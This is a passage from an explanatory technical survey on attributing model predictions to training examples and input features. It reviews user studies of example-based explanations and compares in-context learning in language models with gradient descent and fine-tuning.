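> [h(S + i, F + j) − h(S, F + j)] − [h(S + i, F) − h(S, F)]

The value of a block made up of rows i and columns j is how much more the rows are worth when the columns are available than when they are not, averaged over the orders in which rows and columns could join. The same calculation can score a single cell, which could help an analyst tell whether a low-value record has one very bad entry or several mediocre ones.

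### The cost and noise of retraining

Measuring the effect of erasing each of 50 words takes 51 runs of a finished model. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 by retraining the small version of GPT-2. This took 2,550 training runs, because each of the 51 runs was repeated with 50 random seeds. LIME and datamodels differ in the same way. LIME runs the model once for each on/off pattern, while Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on half the data, to fit datamodels. This was feasible only because each classifier took 17 seconds to train.

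Repeated training runs average out the randomness of training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the output of each run as the average for its training set plus noise, so the difference between one run with an example and one run without it contains the noise of both. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominated the attribution scores, and that the problem was worse in larger models. In *f-INE* (2025), swapping the order of two images of the digit 1 changed the influence scores of a small network. That paper redefines influence as how easily one can distinguish the outputs of many runs with the example from those of many runs without it.

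Zhang and colleagues list inconsistency between runs as a problem that all kinds of attribution share. LIME's scores do vary with its random samples, but taking more samples brings them closer to a fixed answer about one model. In data attribution, averaging over training runs gives an answer about a whole class of models, as Ilyas and colleagues say of their own method. A rejected loan applicant was judged by only one of those models. Fixing the randomness in training, as MAGIC does, gives an answer about that one model.

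One advantage of removing a training example is that it leaves an ordinary training set, whereas blanking out a word can produce an unnatural input. So a solution in one field may not transfer to the other, even though they share formulas. A better way to sample subsets could help both, but a better way to fill in missing words wouldn't help with training data, and averaging over seeds wouldn't fix an unnatural input.

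### Which part of which training example?

Combining the two kinds of attribution may be more useful than treating them as one. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction, then scores the words inside those texts. The paper calls this training-feature attribution and uses it to look for artefacts, which are accidental patterns in a dataset that a model can exploit instead of learning the task. One version of the method takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training text.

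Ratings such as "8/10" are a known artefact in film reviews. Reversing the rating flipped the model's verdict on 34% of test reviews, so the model was using it. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for 78% of the reviews. Six hybrid methods did so for between 48% and 99%, so a hybrid is not always better than integrated gradients.

The advantage is clearer when the test input can't reveal the pattern. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to say yes when the second sentence reuses words from the first. In the test pairs, the second sentence consisted entirely of reused words, so highlighting any of them wouldn't reveal this tendency. The training pairs also contained new words, so highlighting the reused ones could. When the hybrid chose training pairs by similarity, its top word was a reused one 72% or 81% of the time, depending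 on the version, compared with 17% for random choice. When it used influence estimates, the rate was below 40%.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted artefacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them:

| Explanation shown | Artefacts identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
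| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Most students gave up early when they saw only whole training reviews. The study had only nine participants, and all the planted artefacts were single words, which favours highlighting. The method also needs test cases where the artefact causes trouble, and collecting them can be the hardest part.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) extend the idea to images. They added a red square to every training picture of a sheep, but not to those of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test picture. It couldn't highlight the square, which was absent from that picture. The hybrid method highlighted the square in the training pictures.

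They also tested the maps by keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of a picture's pixels and training the network on the result for one step. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random tenth. The pictures came from a set the network hadn't trained on, so the test shows what the network could learn from them next more than what it had already learned.

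Bacha and George motivate their method with an exact split for ridge regression, which also works on the three-case example. The split divides each training case's share among that case's features. The first feature gets all of A's 1 and C's 2, and the second gets nothing. Yet if we change C's second feature from 1 to 2 and retrain, the prediction falls from 3 to 8/3. A zero therefore doesn't mean that the feature had no effect, because the training features also enter the formula through (XᵀX)⁻¹, which the split treats as fixed.

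A more recent hybrid for language models, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), traces training examples to features inside the model instead of to words. It examines 200 fine-tuning examples, some of which show the model refusing harmful requests and others answering harmless ones. Both kinds of example strengthened the link between refusal and a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, but the harmful requests strengthened it more. Few of the 200 examples dealt directly with that subject, and the paper suggests that a larger or better-targeted set could correct the link.

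## Which kind of explanation helps people more?

When Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked students to find planted artefacts, highlighted words worked far better than whole training reviews. But those students were debugging a dataset, while people who use a model usually only need to decide whether to accept one prediction. Similar past cases have often helped more with that decision, although the evidence comes from only a few studies.

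Researchers have measured four outcomes: which explanation people prefer, how confident it makes them, how fair they judge the prediction to be, and how often they make the right decision. An explanation can do well on one and badly on another. For example, if it persuades people to accept every prediction, they will be confident but also accept all the model's mistakes.

### Confidence and preference

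Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, tested explanations of predicted blood-alcohol levels. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, believe this was the first user study of past cases as explanations. By their account, 37 people judged how convincing a prediction was with no explanation, with the past case it was based on, or with a rule, and they found predictions significantly more convincing with a case than with a rule.

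Hanawa and colleagues cite this result as evidence that similar cases give people more confidence than "contributing features" do. That overstates the result, which is about rules rather than lists of feature scores. Convincing people is also useful only if the predictions are right.

Preferences are more evenly split. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people both LIME feature scores and similar training cases, then interviewed them. Eleven preferred the scores, ten preferred the cases, and five had no preference. Those who preferred the scores often found them easier to take in, but seven of the eleven had made better decisions with the cases.

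### Judged fairness

When people judge fairness, past cases tend to do worse. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional stories about people whom a computer had turned down for things like a loan or cheap car insurance. They compared four styles of explanation:

- Case-based explanations described a similar past customer and what happened to that customer.
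- Input influence listed how strongly each feature counted for or against the person.
- Sensitivity explanations gave the changes that would have reversed the decision, much like a counterfactual.
- Demographic explanations gave statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation.

In one online study, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to their ratings. In another, 65 people saw all four styles for the same decision and rated the case-based style consistently lower than the sensitivity style and occasionally lower than the others. Interviews with 19 people suggest why. One participant objected that an employee shouldn't lose a promotion because somebody similar had performed badly, since that person might have done so for other reasons.

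*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four styles with a real model, a logistic regression that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Each of 160 online workers saw one style and rated the fairness of six predictions. The case-based style got somewhat lower ratings than input influence and demographic statistics. These differences were only marginally significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08), and only after adjusting for people's existing attitudes.

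A low rating can be the right response, though. The case-based explanations usually reported how many past defendants with identical features had the predicted outcome. One participant complained that a prediction was based on 22 people, of whom barely half had reoffended. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction, and such even splits were common. For 24% of the test cases, between 45% and 55% of the matching defendants had the predicted outcome. An explanation that hid this weakness might have been rated higher.

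A more useful test is whether ratings fall when a prediction is unfair. Dodge and colleagues included some defendants whose prediction would have changed if their race had been different. Participants rated these predictions as less fair, and the gap was larger with the case-based and sensitivity styles, which describe the individual case, than with the two styles that describe the model or dataset as a whole. Sensitivity explanations exposed the problem most clearly because they stated that a different race would have changed the result. These explanations lowered ratings only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race, and about a third did not think so.

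### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Chen and colleagues also measured decisions. Half of their participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first answered 16 questions alone, then again with a model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with LIME scores, and the other eight with the two most similar training cases, each showing the model's prediction and the true answer.

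The researchers chose the questions so that the model was wrong on six of the 16. Adding up their counts for both tasks gives these numbers of correct answers:

| | LIME scores | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person alone | 95 of 130 | 88 of 130 |
| Model right, with explanation | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Model wrong, person alone | 31 of 78 | 38 of 78 |
| Model wrong, with explanation | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

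People did equally well with either explanation when the model was right, but they did better with similar cases when it was wrong. On the model's mistakes, people shown LIME scores kept only 13 of the 31 correct answers they had reached alone and corrected three wrong ones, so their total fell from 31 to 16. People shown similar cases kept 24 of 38 and corrected ten, so their total fell only from 38 to 34. Overall, people shown similar cases were right about 71% of the time, compared with about 61% for people alone and 62.5% for the model alone.

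This study is small, and Chen and colleagues call its statistics exploratory. It also had no condition with predictions but no explanations, so the wrong predictions themselves may have caused some of the harm in the LIME column. But several earlier studies they cite included that condition, and also found that feature scores led people to accept more wrong predictions.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a much larger study with images. They asked 320 people whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence score, and most also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label. Some pictures showed the varied objects of ImageNet and others showed only dogs, where the labels were breeds. These are the average accuracies:

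| Shown besides the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar images helped most. If the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, people could see that real lorikeets have different colours. In a follow-up, 11 machine-learning researchers were also more accurate with similar images (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%). With dogs, however, similar images made people less accurate than no explanation. The classifier often confused two breeds that look almost alike, so pictures of the wrong breed seemed to confirm its mistake.

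The heatmaps in the fourth row serve as a control, because a separate program made them by marking whatever object stood out, without using the classifier. People who saw them did about as well as people who saw Grad-CAM's, so whatever people gained from Grad-CAM may have had little to do with how the classifier worked. Common automatic tests of heatmaps, which check whether a map covers the labelled object, were only weakly correlated with people's accuracy (0.22 at most).

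The results also depended on the mix of pictures. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures in this table, half of them adversarial examples. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the rest to match the original dataset, similar images gave the best result for dogs too, at 82.9%. This is probably because similar images made people more willing to agree with the classifier. Someone who accepted every label would score only about 33% on the test pictures, where most labels were wrong, but about 73% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

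### What a similar case shows

A similar case can be convincing even if it doesn't depend on the model. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by the distance between raw inputs, which doesn't involve the model. Nguyen and colleagues used the classifier's internal representation but searched only images with the predicted label, so every example appeared to support the prediction, even when the prediction was wrong.

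People also supply the missing reasoning themselves. When they see two similar people with high incomes, they can easily think of a reason why a third should earn as much, such as education or long hours. That reason may be sensible but unrelated to the features the model used.

The useful information in the income and biography study was probably how well the model had predicted the similar cases. In the three-case example, C is the closest case to the query. The user can't judge the model from C's recorded outcome of 2 alone, but if we also show the model's prediction for C, 5/3, they can see that the model was 1/3 too low on a similar case.

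The counts from Chen and colleagues support this explanation. The model was wrong in 78 answers. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong on both similar cases, and people rejected its prediction and answered correctly 20 times. In another 33, it had been right on both similar cases, and people caught only nine of its mistakes (27%), not much better than the 21% they caught with LIME scores. The model was never wrong on both similar cases when its prediction for the new case was right, so errors on both reliably signalled a mistake in this study, but 23 answers are too few to expect the same elsewhere.

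This may also explain a conflicting result from Wang and Yin, who found that examples were worse than feature scores at helping people decide when to rely on a model. Chen and colleagues point out that the study only used examples the model had classified correctly, so people didn't get the warning that a misclassified example provides.

If seeing the model's past mistakes is what helps people, an interface could report the model's error rate on similar cases instead of showing them. But people might also learn from the cases themselves. A few participants in the biography task noticed clues in the examples that they had missed in the original text, such as the name of an organisation. Others asked for highlighting inside the examples, which would combine the two kinds of explanation.

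### Evidence that an explanation catches mistakes

To show that an explanation helps people catch wrong predictions, a study has to compare people who see the same predictions with and without the explanation, and count how often they reject right and wrong predictions separately. Suppose that without an explanation, people reject 40 of 100 wrong predictions and 10 of 100 right ones. If an explanation raises these numbers to 60 and 30, it may only have made people more suspicious. If it raises the first to 60 and leaves the second at 10, people have become better at telling wrong predictions from right ones.

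The heatmaps made without the classifier show why both counts are necessary. People who saw them tended to reject more labels, which made them more accurate on the classifier's mistakes even though the maps contained no information about the classifier. A control like this can also show whether an explanation helps because of what it reveals about the model. To be useful in practice, the explanation should also beat a plain confidence score, which takes less time to read.

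### Choosing examples by purpose

The examples that help somebody understand a correct prediction may not be the ones that help find the cause of a mistake. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, in *AIDE*, propose choosing training examples to suit the user's purpose. Their method computes influence scores and sorts the most influential examples into four groups. For a message that the model classifies as spam, these would be:

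| | Labelled spam | Labelled not spam |
|---|---|---|
| **Pushes towards the prediction** | Support | Support by contrast |
| **Pushes against the prediction** | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

To help a user understand a correct prediction, AIDE shows the two supporting groups of examples; for an ambiguous case it shows "support" and "oppose", and for a wrong prediction all four groups. Within each group, it favours examples that are influential, close to the query and different from one another. For one spam message about a "secret admirer", an ordinary influence function returned four near-copies of the message, which gave the user little new information.

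In one example, a model mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. The supporting dog pictures and the opposing fish pictures all contained people, while the fish pictures in the "support by contrast" group did not. This suggested that the model associated people with dogs. Nematov and colleagues then found other photographs of fish with people that the model had misclassified as dogs.

They also planted labelling rules in the spam data, such as labelling most French messages as spam, and checked whether the explanations included messages that the rule applied to. Across three rules, 88% to 99% of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 52% to 93% for the ordinary influence function. This is decent evidence that AIDE can find relevant training data.

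The evidence that AIDE's explanations help people is weaker. Thirty-three volunteers, from master's students to professors, looked at the explanations and said whether they agreed with statements about them. Among those with advanced knowledge of machine learning, 88% agreed that the explanation for the wrong prediction helped them understand that prediction, compared with 67% of the others. Nematov and colleagues didn't show the volunteers explanations from competing methods, because the volunteers might have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. They also didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

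AIDE also has a problem as a way to catch mistakes, because users must first choose a purpose, which requires an opinion about whether the prediction is right. Someone who wrongly believes it is correct will see only the supporting groups, without the examples that might have changed their mind. Showing opposing examples by default would be safer, though it would give people more to read.

### Older models and language models

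None of these studies tested explanations of text written by a generative language model, and most used older or simpler models. Chen and colleagues used random forests, Nguyen and colleagues used the image network ResNet-34, and Dodge and colleagues used logistic regression. Binns and colleagues used no model. AIDE's spam filter used the language model BERT, but only to choose between two labels.

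The results may not apply to generated answers. People can use similar past cases to spot possible errors only if they know the correct answers and can see where the model went wrong. Most of a language model's pretraining text has no such answers, but labelled demonstrations in a prompt do.

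## What changes when the training examples are in the prompt?

Putting the examples in the prompt changes how they reach the prediction. With θ standing for the parameters:

> ordinary training: prediction = f(query; θ), where training on the examples produces θ
>
> in-context learning: prediction = f(examples, query; θ), where θ stays fixed

Least squares also fits the second form, since it takes a dataset and a new case and returns a prediction. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) makes this comparison for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Unlike least squares, whose procedure a person wrote down, a transformer learns its procedure in training.

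An example in the prompt is part of the model's input, like a feature of the query, so we can remove it and run the model again. For a prompt with 32 demonstrations, measuring every leave-one-out effect takes 33 runs of the trained model, one with the full prompt and 32 with a demonstration removed. The *LoRIF* experiment needed 2,550 training runs for 50 training examples, mostly to average out the randomness of training. Changing the prompt introduces no such randomness because the parameters stay fixed, and a researcher can read the probability of an answer directly.

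Researchers can directly measure the effect of removing a demonstration from the prompt, whereas influence functions only estimate the effect of removing a training example. Even exact Shapley values become practical for short prompts, since ten demonstrations have only 1,024 subsets.

### Both explanations from one calculation

Suppose a model fits least squares to whatever demonstrations are in its prompt. The prompt with A, B, C and the query then contains eleven numbers, and the prediction is 3. These are the slopes of the prediction with respect to all eleven:

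| Line of the prompt | First feature | Second feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0 → 1) | −5/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| B (0, 1 → 0) | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C (1, 1 → 2) | −1 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Query (2, 1) | 4/3 | 1/3 | |

The bottom row contains the familiar weights, and the last column contains the numbers by which least squares multiplies the three outcomes. With an ordinary model, we had to multiply out the formula from opposite ends to get these two lists, but here both are parts of a single gradient. The gradient also contains slopes for the demonstrations' features, which neither list included. For example, raising A's first feature lowers the prediction, because a smaller weight is then enough to reach A's outcome of 1.

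To score a whole demonstration, Ye and colleagues add up the scores of its tokens. Doing the same with the numbers in each line gives the middle column below. The right-hand column sets the item to zero and runs the model again. (A demonstration made up of zeros has no effect on a least-squares fit, so this is the same as deleting it.)

| Item | Input times gradient | Full prediction minus prediction after erasure |
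|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | −2/3 | −1 |
| Demonstration B | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstration C | +2/3 | +1 |
| Query, first feature | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Query, second feature | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In each column, the first three scores are an instance-based explanation and the last two are an input attribution, although one method produced all five from one input. The erasure scores for A, B and C are the leave-one-out effects that previously required retraining, with the signs reversed because we now subtract in the opposite order.

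The two methods agree on the query because the prediction is linear in the query's features. The prediction isn't linear in the demonstrations, so input times gradient gives only two thirds of their true effect, which is exactly twice the influence function's estimate. The factor of two arises because multiplying all of A's numbers by s multiplies its squared error by s², which has the same effect as giving A a weight of s² in training, and near s = 1, s² changes twice as fast as s. A gradient therefore has much the same weakness in a prompt as in a training set, but checking it in a prompt takes only one run.

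The total for A is negative because its features score −5/3, which outweighs the +1 from its outcome.

Another difference between the two families disappears in a prompt. Erasing the query's second feature gave a prediction of 8/3, while retraining without that feature gave 3. In a prompt, both are erasures. Erasing the query's feature blanks out one number, and retraining without the feature becomes blanking it out in every line.

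### How attention can perform gradient descent

The least-squares model in the prompt is less artificial than it may seem, because a transformer can learn from its prompt by gradient descent without changing any parameters. In an attention layer, each earlier token supplies two vectors, a key and a value. The current token supplies a third, which is also called a query. The layer compares the query with each key by a dot product and uses the results to weight the values. Standard attention first passes the dot products through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention skips that step:

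> output = Σᵢ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ · query)

Now take one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations, starting from weights of zero. The loss is the sum of (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient is 2 Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 this is −2 Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so a step of size η gives

> w = 2η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Applying these weights to the query x gives

> prediction = w · x = 2η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is linear attention, with the demonstrations' features as keys, their outcomes as values and 2η as a scaling factor. In the three-case example, the dot products with the query are 2, 1 and 3, and the outcomes are 1, 0 and 2. With a step size η of 0.1, the layer outputs 0.2 × (2 + 0 + 6) = 1.6, the same prediction as after the first step of ordinary training. A again contributes 0.4, B nothing and C 1.2.

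von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out explicit weights for such a layer. Each further step of gradient descent needs a further layer, but no layer has to store w. Instead, it subtracts from each outcome the part that the step already explains. After the first layer, the outcomes 1, 0 and 2 become errors of 0.4, −0.4 and 1. A second layer does the same calculation on the errors and raises the prediction to 2.28.

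They then trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, with ten examples of a new task in each prompt. Its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent, and so did its weights, once the comparison allowed for different matrices that have the same effect. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for curvature. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also used linear regression, and the predictions of its trained transformers came close to those of ordinary least squares on noiseless data.

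Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models. If we ignore softmax, the output of an attention layer splits into a part from the query's own text and a part from the demonstrations:

> output = (W + ΔW) q, where ΔW = Σᵢ valueᵢ keyᵢᵀ, summed over the demonstration tokens

Without demonstrations, the layer would apply W to the vector q, so adding them acts like changing the layer's weights. Dai and colleagues therefore describe in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". But the same algebra works for any text placed before the query, even text that contains no demonstrations, and it doesn't show that the implied weight update reduces any loss.

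*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) has a similar limitation. It shows that in a whole transformer block (an attention layer followed by a small network), the context has the same effect as a rank-one change to the network's first weight matrix and a change to the biases. A rank-one matrix is the product of one column and one row. Such a change always exists. If the context shifts the vector entering a matrix W from a to a + d, then adding W d aᵀ/|a|² to W and applying the result to a gives the same output, whatever d is.

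### Do language models really do this?

Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for one pass over the same demonstrations, in the same order, and changed only the parameters that produce keys and values. With the demonstrations in the prompt instead, the models got 86% and 89% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected right. Part of this agreement comes from in-context learning being accurate in general. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model with demonstrations in its prompt was right on 92% of the corrected cases and 93% of all the reviews.

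Cosine similarity measures whether the two methods changed the attention outputs in the same direction. It averaged 0.19 for one model and 0.23 for the other, compared with about 0 for random changes.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in that measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs before subtracting them, and this rescaling can give two unrelated random changes a cosine of 0.25 if they are large enough. Deutch and colleagues removed the rescaling and repeated the test on untrained models, which can't learn in context. Trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 across five datasets. A second measure, based on changes in attention weights, gave the theory more support. On one dataset the trained model scored 0.31 and an untrained one scored 0.05, but on two others the untrained model scored slightly higher.

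In-context learning also differs structurally from gradient descent. In a forward pass, the demonstrations can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas a layer's gradient also depends on the layers after it. When Deutch and colleagues trained each layer separately to predict the next token, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

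Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to using the regression experiments as evidence about language models. The transformers in those experiments were trained only on prompts made of input-output pairs from the same kind of task as the test, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and its ability to learn from demonstrations emerges along the way. They also point out that the explicit weights contain far more zeros than the weights of the language model LLaMA. This point is weaker, because von Oswald and colleagues need only certain products of matrices to match, and matrices with fewer zeros can have the same product.

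Shen and colleagues' best argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent is that in-context learning is more sensitive to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. When the team put the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied clearly more than they did after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning method processed examples one at a time. In-context learning in this model therefore can't be exactly equivalent to batch gradient descent, although it could still loosely resemble it.

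Transformers can perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompts, and small ones trained for regression apparently do something close to it. The evidence that pretrained language models in effect fine-tune themselves is much weaker. This matters for explanation because some methods for scoring demonstrations are based on the gradient-descent account.

### Prompting with an example and training on it

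The two processes could have similar effects even if they work differently. If so, researchers could estimate the influence of a training example by putting it in a prompt, without gradients or access to the parameters.

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, tested this. They gave each candidate example three scores:

- The prompting score is the share of test questions whose correct answer becomes more probable when the example is in the prompt.
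- The training score does the same after one training step on the example.
- The gradient score is the dot product of the example's loss gradient with those of the test questions, a simplified influence function.

The test questions were instructions such as "Write a poem about the Autumn". The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, with the correlation for the language model Pythia-1b first and the one for Llama-3.2-3B second:

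| Candidate examples | Prompting and gradient | Prompting and training step | Training step and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Plain questions | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions about a given text | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Raw pretraining text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

Prompting was a reasonable substitute when the candidates were also instructions, and nearly useless otherwise. The last column shows that the gradient score agreed well with an actual training step for every kind of text, so it wasn't the problem. Even among instructions, prompting agreed less with the gradient as the candidates became less similar to the test questions, and similar content didn't help when the task was different.

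This is a serious limitation for tracing what a language model knows, because most of its training data is raw text. Prompting looks more useful for choosing fine-tuning data. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1b on 700 examples drawn from the best-scoring ones. A language model acting as judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in up to 62% of comparisons when prompting had ranked the data, and in up to 64% when gradients had. Scoring the whole dataset took 10 hours of GPU time with prompting and 90 with gradients. Some of the agreement between the two methods may just reflect the quality of the examples, since a clear, well-written example should score well on both.

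Another experiment used a small transformer on linear regression, where the similarity could be controlled exactly. Prompting and gradients agreed when the demonstration followed the same linear rule as the test case and had similar features. The agreement broke down with more demonstrations in the prompt, possibly because examples have effects together that they don't have separately.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, also choose fine-tuning data by testing each example as a demonstration and measuring how much easier it makes related instructions for the model. Models fine-tuned on the best 10% of the data beat models fine-tuned on all of it, with wins exceeding losses by 17% to 31% of the test instructions. This is weak evidence that good demonstrations make good training data, because every selection method compared beat the full dataset, including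 three that never test an example as a demonstration. Two of those three did slightly better than Han and Huang's method in one of the four settings.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) made a more direct comparison by giving a model the same examples in the prompt and through fine-tuning. They used 16 examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding 7 to a number. Their main model, with half a billion parameters, got almost nothing right without examples. It got 89.3% right with the examples in the prompt and between 86.5% and 88.2% across four kinds of fine-tuning. The much larger accuracy gaps that Dai and Shen reported therefore aren't inevitable, though these tasks are easier than most.

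The fine-tuned models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of the test items. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right about 79% of the time, so this agreement is little evidence of a shared process. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models gave the same wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time.

In-context learning and fine-tuning also differed when Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer. In-context learning still got 89% right, while one type of fine-tuning, which changed a single weight matrix, fell to 48%. Testing only the original wording would not have shown this difference.

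### What the model already knew

Attribution over a prompt holds the model's parameters θ fixed, so the scores can't measure what training contributed to the answer. If the answer depends mostly on what the model learned in training, the demonstrations may all score near zero.

An early experiment suggested that something like this was common. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of choosing an answer, and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. The random labels lowered performance by an average of 2.6 percentage points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Random labels would affect least squares much more. Changing only C's outcome from 2 to 0 would lower the prediction from 3 to 1.

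Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When the models predicted labels in the usual way, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with using random labels from the correct set. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and what format to use. The model can already distinguish a positive review from a negative one, and the demonstrations show that this is the task.

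The result was never universal, since always using wrong labels lowered one model's classification score by nearly 10 points. It also looks dated now, because *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) changed the labels and found that larger models can learn a new mapping from the prompt. Whether a demonstration's label matters therefore depends on the model and also on the task, since a model can't recognise a rule that has just been invented.

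Models' internal states also provide evidence that demonstrations work partly by identifying a task. Skianis and Likas build on earlier findings that demonstrations shift the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the query is. Adding this shift, called a task vector, to a run without demonstrations reproduces much of their effect. When Skianis and Likas asked four leading AI models to edit a small model's weights so that it would do the task without demonstrations, the usual strategy was to measure the task vector and write it into the weights. A task vector combines the effects of all the demonstrations, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

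### Correct demonstrations that do harm

Demonstrations can lower accuracy even when their labels are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the demonstrations and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. Both are correct examples of the same task. But with all 32 demonstrations edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

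The models had clear instructions to classify sentiment, so they probably didn't fail because the task was unclear. Replacing reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" hurt performance much less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred from the repeated negation that reversing the sentiment was part of the rule. The largest models in two newer families, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, were almost unaffected.

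Demonstrations can lower accuracy even when they haven't been edited. On the hardest logic problems tested, Gemma-4-31B got 87.3% right without demonstrations and 85.9% with eight correct, unedited ones. The difference is small, but it shows that a strong model doesn't necessarily benefit from examples.

Qiu and colleagues define a demonstration's usefulness as its leave-one-out effect on the error rate, averaged over the queries of interest. By this definition, the same correct example can help with one set of queries and hurt with another, which checking the labels of a training set or a prompt won't reveal.

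### Order and combinations

Unlike least squares, a language model can give a different answer when its examples are reordered, so a demonstration's score depends partly on its position. Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 reviews and compared the results of placing them in different positions. Llama-2-7B got 58.1% right when the edited reviews came last, next to the query, and 70.1% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 92.8% when they came last and 85.2% when they came first. This is another reason to block attention to a demonstration, as Ye and colleagues do with tokens, instead of deleting it, which moves the others.

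In most language models, each token's representation depends on the tokens before it, so each demonstration also affects how the model represents the later ones. Removing the first demonstration therefore removes its direct effect on the answer and changes the representations of all the others. Leave-one-out measures the total effect correctly but can't separate these two parts.

Even without this, an item's effect can depend on which others are present, as case A's does in least squares. The edited film reviews show the same problem on a larger scale. Editing a random 16 of the 32 reviews lowered Llama-2-7B's score by less than two points, and editing the other 16 as well lowered it by another 38. Someone who tested the reviews one at a time, each among 31 unedited ones, would probably have concluded that the edits were harmless.

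## How are individual demonstrations scored?

Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a prediction through its effect on the model's parameters. A demonstration in a prompt doesn't change the parameters, so the formula has no parameter change to estimate. Zhou (2024) writes in the conference slides for *DETAIL*, "There is no 'gradient' for ICL" (in-context learning).

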